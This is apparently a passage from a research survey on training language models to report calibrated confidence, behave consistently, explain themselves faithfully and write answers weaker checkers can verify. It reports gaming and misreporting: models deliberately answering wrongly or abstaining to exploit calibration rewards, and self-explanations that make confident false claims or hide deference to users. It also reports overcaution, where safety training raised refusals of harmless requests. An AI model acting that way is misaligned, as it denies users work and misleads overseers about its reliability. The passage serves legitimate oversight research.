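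Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared penalty. With log loss, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest model's expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which at p = 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a higher reward, ln 1 = 0, and this remains the better option until p reaches about 0.65. Doubling the squared penalty also makes deliberate failure score higher when p is below 0.5. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt, and a negative entry means that failing on purpose scores higher.

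| True chance of success | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | RLCR with penalty doubled | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues tested the log version on a guessing game in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with log loss soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. The model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions, however, the log version did not collapse in this way and was only 2.6 percentage points less accurate than RLCR, so a model does not always learn to cheat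 during training even when the reward favours it.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained models with the right-or-wrong reward, then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of their answers were right. In the table, "elsewhere" means the average over five or six benchmarks outside the training task.

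| Training task and method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
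| The same, with a second model | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With RLCR, accuracy was less than one point lower on the training tasks. On other tasks, it was 2.3 points higher after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. RLCR improved calibration much more than it changed accuracy. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every HotpotQA answer, although 37% of them were wrong.

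The model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones improved less than its calibration did. On HotpotQA the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% every time would have scored 0.24, so most of the gain came from correcting uniform overconfidence. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward already had a usable signal of its errors in the average probability of the words in its answers. These probabilities were far too high, but their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tasks, where the AUROC of word probabilities was only 0.60. However, RLCR's calibration error on those tasks was 0.21, which would mislead a user who took its stated confidence literally.

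Two other open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, also kept nearly all their accuracy with RLCR. Their calibration improved, but on HotpotQA their AUROC reached only 0.58.

The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, that instruction reduced the calibration error of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, and it then wrote less than half as much text.

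In one variant of RLCR, accuracy fell sharply, mostly because of how the model formatted its answers. Before training the model on mathematics, Damani and colleagues showed it 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis. This improved its calibration, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the instructions telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

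### When being wrong is the easiest way to be honest

An earlier approach rewarded calibration alone. When Damani and colleagues used only the squared penalty to continue training the model that was right on 63% of HotpotQA questions, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which incur no penalty. When they applied the penalty only to the text of the analysis and the confidence, not to the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Calibration error was then 0.08, but the AUROC was just 0.53.

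Tan and colleagues looked for milder forms of this collapse in a July 2026 comparison. They trained three small models with different rewards and counted refusals as wrong answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on a version of HotpotQA in which the hard questions lack both necessary sources. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention.

| Reward | Accuracy | Abstentions | Accuracy, hard questions | Abstentions, hard questions | AUROC |
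|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.5% | 13.3% | 11.4% | 26.6% | 0.76 |
| Right-or-wrong | 43.7% | 2.8% | 21.3% | 6.0% | 0.74 |
| RLCR | 41.7% | 12.5% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 0.78 |
| RLCR with penalty doubled | 37.0% | 29.2% | 13.8% | 52.6% | 0.85 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 33.3% | 39.6% | 10.5% | 66.4% | 0.88 |
| The same, with log loss weighted 0.19 | 43.2% | 4.1% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 0.74 |
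| Squared penalty only | 1.0% | 94.5% | 0.1% | 95.5% | 0.98 |

Models trained with rewards that incentivize failure abstained more often, mostly on hard questions, as the expected rewards imply. Reducing the weight on log loss removed nearly all of the incentive to fail, and accuracy recovered.

The AUROC rises as the model gives up more often, because a refusal with zero confidence counts as a failure that the model predicted with certainty. The effect was stronger in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly stopped answering when trained with correctness minus log loss. Its accuracy on the same task was 9.5%, compared with 42.0% under the right-or-wrong reward. Choosing between the two by AUROC alone would still have favored correctness minus log loss, which scored 0.97 against 0.53.

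Qwen3-4B was two points less accurate when trained with RLCR than with the right-or-wrong reward. On easy questions the two were almost equal, at 66.4% and 66.6%, so the loss came from the harder ones. This may be because RLCR rewards progress on hard questions less. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the right-or-wrong reward but only 0.02 to RLCR's, because 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02. Honest attempts still earn more reward than refusals, but training encourages them only weakly, and the model abstained about as often as it had before training. Some users might prefer this, since "not enough information" is a reasonable reply when both sources are missing, even if a guess would be right a fifth of the time.

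Other results only partly match the theory. With either log loss or the doubled squared penalty, Qwen2.5-3B stopped giving any right answers on a set of difficult mathematics problems, while its accuracy on easier problems fell by at most four points. The theory predicts this difference, since a wrong answer earns more reward than an attempt at the right one only where success is unlikely. But a reward that Tan and colleagues had proved safe also reduced accuracy on the difficult set from 42% to 26%. In Google's Gemma 4 E2B, the doubled penalty did more damage than log loss, although log loss rewards failure over a wider range of questions. The proof concerns the best strategy, which training may not find.

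### Training a model to abstain, or training something to check it

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026) returned to announced thresholds in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, telling Qwen3-14B the required confidence τ with each question. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. They trained the model in four ways, each with three random seeds, and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which it had not seen in training. They compared it with two filters on the original model's answers. One used the model's own estimate, rescaled, of how likely its answer was to be true. The other was a selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 answers to recognise right ones.

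| Method | Answered, TriviaQA | Wrong among these | Average score | Answered, NQ-Open | Wrong among these | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best of the four trained models | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter on the model's own estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
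| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The study's three planned comparisons between trained models were inconclusive, because all three 99% intervals contain zero and each difference changed sign between seeds. Comparing eight attempts at a time instead of four raised the average TriviaQA score by 0.008 (−0.023 to 0.034), training on each question at several thresholds raised it by 0.010 (−0.025 to 0.057), and making the reward depend on the announced threshold raised it by 0.036 (−0.022 to 0.084). These comparisons were between versions of the same method, so they don't show that training to abstain is useless. In an earlier phase of the project, penalizing mistakes raised Qwen3-14B's score by 0.17 compared with the right-or-wrong reward.

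Training did little to make the model respond to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the model's answer rate on TriviaQA by only about two percentage points. One possible cause, which Terven and colleagues identify, is that reinforcement learning compares each attempt at a question with the other attempts. If all eight attempts are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount and the comparison stays the same. The model can learn the penalty for a mistake only when some attempts abstain and others don't.

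The selector scored slightly but consistently higher than the filter, by 0.018 (interval 0.010 to 0.026). At the lower threshold it answered about as many questions as the filter and made fewer errors. At the higher threshold the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector let through about a fifth, of which 11% were wrong. Training all three selectors took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs, and left the answering model unchanged. But on NQ-Open, a set of questions from a different source, every method scored below zero, the score for never answering. A check of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, but correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

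A checker can also stop a model before it finishes its answer. *Knowing When to Quit*, from April 2026, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small probe on its internal activations to estimate, after every word fragment, the chance that the final answer will be right. The model stops when this estimate falls below the value the developer assigns to abstaining. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the probe stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point whether to abstain. At the same stopping rate, a Qwen model with 43% accuracy when it answered everything reached 91% with the probe and 75% with the best fixed-point method.

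Coverage of 10% is an extreme setting, at which Phi-3-mini correctly answered 6.4% of all the problems, fewer than half of those it could solve. But the probe worked at every level of abstention tested and usually stopped the model in the first half of its reasoning. It also worked on a second set of mathematics problems without retraining.

### What an observer learns from the signal

Honest confidence helps weaker observers most. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes to judge whether a model's answer was right. Some classifiers used the output of a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and others used RLCR's output with the stated confidence removed. The two smaller classifiers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did better with RLCR's output, which includes the analysis of uncertainty. The 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either, apparently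 because it could find the weak points in a solution without that analysis.

Each stated confidence applies to a single answer. A user who sees 40% beside an answer knows to check it, but doesn't learn which future questions the model will get wrong. RLCR changes the confidence the model reports far more than it changes which questions the model gets wrong. The number also doesn't carry over to another attempt at the same question. The model's confidence varied little when it analysed one answer repeatedly, but noticeably more when it solved the question again. An observer could run the model on many questions to find the subjects in which its confidence is low, without needing an answer key. The results would be least reliable in unfamiliar subjects, where the model's stated confidence is furthest from its actual accuracy and its confidences in competing answers can add up to more than 100%.

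In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to report on its own conduct. The model answers a request and then, when asked, writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut does not reduce the model's reward. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

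A confession discloses what the model has already done. It doesn't estimate the chance that a sincere answer is mistaken, and a sincere mistake leaves the model with nothing to confess. A user who reads a confession can still reject the answer, unless an agent has already acted on that answer.

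## Training for consistent behaviour and accurate self-description

Users see a model's stated confidence or confession only after it has answered. To foresee a failure earlier, an observer needs a model that treats the same problem the same way each time, or one that can describe beforehand what it will do. Researchers have trained models to do both. Consistency training makes future failures easier to predict from past ones, but it can also turn an occasional mistake into one the model always makes. Training models to describe themselves has worked well when the developer knew what the description had to cover, such as refusals or a planted hint. On the varied mistakes that models make in ordinary use, trained explanations have helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

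### Penalising disagreement between wordings

Consistency regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss when a model treats two versions of an input differently:

L = L_task + λ·D(p(·|x), p(·|x′)).

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, x is an input, x′ is a reworded or otherwise perturbed version of it, and p(·|x) is the model's probability distribution over outputs given x. D measures how far apart the distributions for x and x′ are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a developer can apply it to any input that a program can reword.

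Suppose a model assigns the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another. If D is the squared difference, the penalty is 0.36. The penalty falls to zero when the two probabilities match, whether at 0.9 or at 0.3. Only L_task rewards the right answer, and only on labelled questions. If the developer holds the output for x fixed and trains the output for x′ to match it, the model learns to repeat its answer to the original wording even when that answer is wrong.

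Matching the probabilities across wordings doesn't make single answers repeatable. The erratic model from the opening example could have a 60% chance of success under every wording, which would make D zero, and its answers would still change from run to run. To remove that variation, a developer has to reward agreement between sampled answers. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, two independent samples agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which rises and falls with outcome consistency. Agreement is least likely when p is one half, so training pushes a question that the model gets right 60% of the time towards 100%, and one that it gets right 40% of the time towards zero.

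When a model is trained to always give its likelier answer, the effect on accuracy depends on how often that answer is right. If the model starts with a 0.6 chance of being right on 80% of questions and a 0.4 chance on the rest, accuracy rises from 56% to 80%. With an even split, accuracy stays at 50%, but the model now gets half the questions wrong every time. An observer who knows which ones can foresee every failure, but a user can no longer get a right answer to them by trying again.

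Developers can use the same loss to train a model to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's suggested answer. Here x is the question alone and x′ is the question with the suggestion. Chua and colleagues did this in 2024 and called it bias-augmented consistency training. It teaches a model to reason about a question with the cue as it would without it. A model that has learned this perfectly is equally accurate with and without the cue. That is an improvement when suggestions are mostly wrong, but the model also stops benefiting from correct suggestions and keeps every error it made on the question alone.

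### How far current models vary

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) measured how much small changes to an instruction affect whether models follow it. The study used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. A language model wrote nine close variants of each instruction. Three reworded the instruction, three added a compatible extra requirement, and three changed a detail or the task. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words became a request for around 450. The score, reliable@10, is the share of instructions for which a model satisfies the original and all nine variants. The models always chose the most likely next word, so the differences came from the prompts, not random sampling.

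The table gives results for five of the 46 models.

| Model | Original instruction | Original and three rewordings | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 77.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

Rewording alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points. Most of its decline came from variants that changed the task slightly, which a user might also expect it to handle. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the 26 open models on the original instructions but 7th on all ten versions.

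The drop is much smaller than it would be if each model had failed each version independently at its rate for the originals. In that case, GPT-5 would have passed all ten versions only 66% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B 0.4% of the time. The models' failures therefore cluster on particular instructions, and a failure under one wording makes failure under the others more likely. Like outcome consistency, reliable@10 also depends on accuracy, so a model that failed all ten versions of an instruction would score zero on it despite being perfectly consistent.

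Dong and colleagues asked two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to rate how confident they were of following a prompt. The ratings predicted failures hardly better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55. A probe of the models' activations, trained on 400 prompts, reached 0.76 for both. The activations therefore contained information about coming failures that the ratings did not convey.

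Dong and colleagues improved consistency by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the benchmark's instructions, using answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks. The model's reliable@10 rose above 45%. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, slightly lowered the score. The answers in the successful run were correct as well as consistent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. Sampling several answers and keeping one that passed the check worked better still, and with three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B. However, this method requires a program that can check the answers.

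### What untrained explanations tell an observer

An observer can also ask a model to explain its behaviour. Researchers judge such explanations by simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, usually with the help of its explanation. An explanation can sound sensible without making these predictions more accurate.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and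 abandoned a correct prediction.

Explanations helped far more when language models did the predicting, with gains of about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a judge predict a model may not help a user do the same.

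An explanation can also help someone predict a model's answers without revealing anything about that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three small open models would answer questions about a passage. When GPT-5-mini read a model's step-by-step reasoning on one question, its predictions on another were exactly right 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. But Llama's reasoning added 24 points to predictions about Llama and about 18 to predictions about the other two models, so about three quarters of its benefit came from information about the passage. Without this comparison between models, researchers can mistake help with the task for self-knowledge.

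### Self-CTRL: making descriptions and behaviour agree

In *Self-CTRL* (MIT, June 2026), Pres, Ruis and colleagues directly train a model's behaviour and self-descriptions to agree. In their motivating example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it would not produce discriminatory content, then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. Ordinary training scores the two outputs separately, so it does not penalise the contradiction.

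The method starts with a pair of prompts. One is a concrete request, and the other asks the model how it handles requests of that kind. The model answers each prompt without seeing its answer to the other. A judge then scores how well the explanation e fits the behaviour b, and training minimises

L = −E[φ(e, b)],

where φ is the judge's score and E is the average over sampled pairs. In practice, the model writes several explanations, which the judge compares with one reference behaviour, and several behaviours, which it compares with one reference explanation. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer can update only the explanations, only the behaviour, or both. Explanation training makes the description fit what the model already does, and behaviour training makes the model do what it has said.

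Pres and colleagues tested explanation training on a problem with an exact answer. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, but gave it the numerical chance for only 50. For 40 of the others, they rewarded the model for stating a chance that fitted its own simulated flips. They used the remaining ten to test whether the skill carried over. They measured agreement between the stated chances and the model's own flips with R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for always guessing the average. On the ten test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a model that had learned the true chances of the other 90.

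The main experiment by Pres and colleagues concerned refusals. The model described its policy on broad categories of request, such as those involving privacy or hate speech. Eight copies of the original Llama, each instructed to apply a different moral outlook, then judged whether the model's responses followed the stated policy.

| Measure | Untrained | Explanation training | Both | Behaviour training |
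|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Predicted refusals that came true | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Successful attacks on HarmBench | 15% | Below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97% or 99% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

Simulatability gain is how much an explanation improves an observer's accuracy, divided by the largest possible improvement. The observer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Without explanations, its predictions for the untrained model were right about 73% of the time. The formula implies that the untrained model's explanations lowered this to about 71%, and that explanations produced after training raised it to about 95%.

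Behaviour training, by contrast, raised Gemini's accuracy without an explanation to 78.5%, so the model had become easier to predict without reading its policy. With the policy, accuracy fell to about 72%. Pres and colleagues suggest that training the model to satisfy a vague rule mostly pushed it towards generic good behaviour, which Gemini already expected. A comparison model, trained without a stated policy to give responses it would itself endorse, matched predicted refusals slightly better than the model trained to follow its policy. The policy therefore seems to have contributed little to the change in behaviour.

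For the second row of the table, Gemini read the policy and wrote new requests, some that the model should refuse and some that it should answer. After explanation training, the model also answered 99% of the requests Gemini had written for it to answer. The third row uses HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

Behaviour training cut successful attacks from 15% to 0.5%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 99% to 90%. In a test of 300 requests, that is a rise from about 3 refusals to about 30. Pres and colleagues give the untrained model's rate as 97%, not 99%, in their comparison with explanation training. Accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62% in every setting. However, Pres and colleagues used only 200 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points and the test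 could have missed a modest loss. Each run also used a single random seed.

### Why vague rules score well

In early versions of the refusal experiment, the model often settled on the same principle, such as "be safe", for every kind of request. It may have been following its own interpretation of that principle, but an observer can't use the principle to predict which requests the model will refuse.

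The judge's question favours vague rules. A specific rule that correctly describes 95% of a model's responses can score at most about 0.95 on average, while "Be safe" can score close to 1 because it is compatible with nearly every response. The coin experiment avoids this problem because its reward is a proper scoring rule, the average logarithm of the probability that the stated chance of heads gives to each flip's outcome. If 70 of 100 flips land heads, stating 0.7 scores −0.61 and stating a noncommittal 0.5 scores −0.69.

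Pres and colleagues wanted the refusal judges to estimate how likely each response was under the stated rule, as in the coin experiment. But the estimates varied too little to train on, and the judges tended to reward responses they rated as good, regardless of the rule. The team therefore asked the judges only whether the response complied with the rule, a choice they consider their biggest limitation.

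The team discouraged vague rules in other ways. They prompted the model to name concrete things it would and would not write, and the conditions for each. They merged overlapping principles into ten distinct categories so that one general principle could not cover them all. The judges had conflicting outlooks, which were meant to make them disagree about loosely worded rules. To stop the model from promising to refuse everything and then doing so, the team rewarded it for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instruction training whenever they updated the model's behaviour.

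These measures need training data that include both refusals and compliance. Qwen3-8B answered almost every request from the start, so the judges had little reason to prefer a precise rule about its refusals to a vague one. Its consistency score rose, but Gemini became only slightly better at predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour.

Even the successful Llama model raised its score without describing the behaviour an observer would most want to know about. Before training, its stated rule was that it would not promote discrimination, but it agreed to search university applications for signs that minority candidates might struggle with "traditional values". After explanation training it still agreed, and its rule now excluded only things like instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. When asked about human control over AI, it gave a similar list that began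 with hacking credit cards. The judges had instructions to reject irrelevant rules, but they gave both full marks. An observer can learn from such rules that the model refuses very little. The rules may also have made predicted refusals easier to confirm, because Gemini's test requests then concerned extreme harms that most models refuse anyway.

Pres and colleagues also warn that rewarding agreement may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. An experienced chess player, for example, might have to give up a good move because no short rule predicts it. They found only a limited loss, but they tested refusals and multiple-choice answers, which leave little room for such strategies, so the tests were unlikely to reveal this problem. The risk comes from changing the model's behaviour, and explanation training kept behaviour close to the original, so it was much less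 likely to remove a skill.

### Reasoning that admits what swayed the answer

Self-CTRL trains a model to describe a general policy. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (February 2026), Hase and Potts instead train the reasoning that a model writes before a particular answer. They reward reasoning that lets an observer predict how the model would have answered a different version of the question. The observer needs to learn from the reasoning what the answer depended on, but doesn't need to check whether the reasoning is sound.

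In the main experiments, the different version lacked a cue. Hase and Potts added a cue to a two-option question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the options, and ran the model with and without it. A second language model, the simulator, read the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, then predicted the answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the original model rewrote its reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator got it right. The training loss on each example is

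L = −R log p(r⁺) − 0.4R log(1 − p(r⁻)),

where r⁺ is reasoning and an answer that led to a correct prediction, r⁻ is a version that led to a wrong one, and R gives extra weight to cases where the reasoning made a difference to the simulator. The first term makes the helpful version more likely and the second makes the misleading version less likely.

One test question asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and included the user's opinion that it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but didn't acknowledge that this had influenced the answer. After training, its reasoning stated that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. The answer was the same, but the reasoning now showed that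 the model was deferring to the user.

The observer's score is the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers that it catches and the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. For gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. On one set of logic problems, the observer caught 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. An observer who saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

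Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points, though on a separate set of science and engineering questions it fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%. Hase and Potts did not penalise the model for following cues. Their method leaves the resulting errors in place but makes them easier to foresee, whereas consistency training tries to remove a cue's influence.

The method worked less well on other changes to the question. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, such as ones that asked about different objects or changed "most" to "least", and trained the model on those instead. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and it fell slightly on MMLU. On two of the four sets where it improved, an observer who saw only the answers improved as well, so the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training also helped less with cues that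 argued against an option, raising the observer's score from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues that argued for one.

A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why planted cues are the easy case. They moved the cue into the version the model had not yet seen, so the model had to say in advance how a cue would affect it, with no way to know which cue would appear. For example, it might discuss a hidden comment marking the correct answer when the other version cited a professor.

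### When trained explanations mislead

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried to cover a much wider range of behaviour. Their program, CHIVE, searches conversations, most of them real, for unexpected responses, then edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function that generates random numbers. It did so in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

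Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in two ways. Some copies learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Their predictions improved greatly on new conversations, including some from a different source, and were about as accurate as those Claude Opus 4.8 made from reading the same conversations.

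Other copies learned to write an open-ended explanation of what had caused a response. The team gave these explanations to five observer models of different strengths. Explanations written before training helped none of the observers, while those written after training helped the weakest and made the strongest worse. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, many of them false.

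The two skills differed widely in the smaller Qwen model. In one test, the user gave an opinion on a moral question and the model agreed. The copy trained on yes-or-no questions predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. The copy trained to write explanations cited the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. It had learned to give a plausible cause whether or not it was the real one. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had mattered and 31% of those where it hadn't.

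Several differences could explain why training helped observers in the two earlier studies but misled strong observers here. The best-supported explanation is the range of possible causes. A model can learn whether a named factor mattered more easily than it can pick the right factor out of many. Hase and Potts planted a single obvious cue, while the CHIVE conversations were long and contained many things that might have influenced the response. Hase and Potts's own gain shrank from about 35 points with planted cues to two with general changes, with the same training method. This comparison is not exact, because the two figures come from different measures and the general questions were ones on which the model and the simulator had disagreed, but it is consistent with the contrast between the two Qwen copies.

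The type of training may matter too. Self-CTRL and Counterfactual Simulation Training reward an explanation for fitting or predicting the model's actual behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to imitate explanations that an investigating model had written after running experiments. Claude Opus investigated the smaller Qwen model, and the larger Qwen model investigated itself. Imitation teaches the style of a well-tested explanation, including its confidence, but doesn't directly penalise specific claims that are false. Researchers could separate the effect of training type from that of the range of causes by rewarding explanations of CHIVE conversations according to how much they help a strong observer.

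The result also depends on the observer's strength. Opus 4.8 predicted Gemma's behaviour from the conversation alone with an AUROC of about 0.81, so an explanation could help only if it was more reliable than Opus's own judgement. A weak observer can gain from an explanation that is only roughly right. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, too, the weaker judge gained about twice as much as the stronger one. A developer who tests explanations only on a weak observer could therefore adopt training that makes a strong overseer worse at foreseeing failures.

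A model doesn't seem to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. For questions of this kind, a developer could train a separate model to make the predictions and leave the original unchanged. If the model has to predict its own behaviour, the developer can penalise changes in its ordinary responses during training. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B, this penalty left the model's normal behaviour almost unchanged but didn't make its predictions more accurate.

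## Training answers that a weaker checker can verify

An observer who can't predict a model's answer may still be able to check it afterwards, if the model has set out its reasoning clearly. Researchers have trained models to do this with prover-verifier games, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, judges them. In the first test with language models, the game kept solutions easy for people to check, but the model was about 20 percentage points less accurate than one trained only for correctness. A newer version avoids this loss by having a separate model rewrite finished solutions. Nobody has yet tested whether people can check the rewritten solutions more easily, and the training does little to reward the rewriting model for exposing a mistake.

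### The original game

The idea comes from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but honest verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a way to train neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends the verifier a message and earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

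Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, and the prover then responds as well as it can, every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information, because the verifier could use any clue to the truth against it. If both commit at once, the game can also reach an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover.

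In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign or, if there was none, of the patch that looked most like one. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to deceive it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim, whereas a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated rejected none.

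### One round of training with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to written solutions of grade-school mathematics problems. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover now has to find the answer as well as defend it. Completeness therefore means the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real networks can't achieve either perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for approximate versions.

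Each round begins with the verifier. It starts from its original weights and trains on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. For a right solution z⁺ and a wrong solution z⁻ to the same problem, the main part of the loss is

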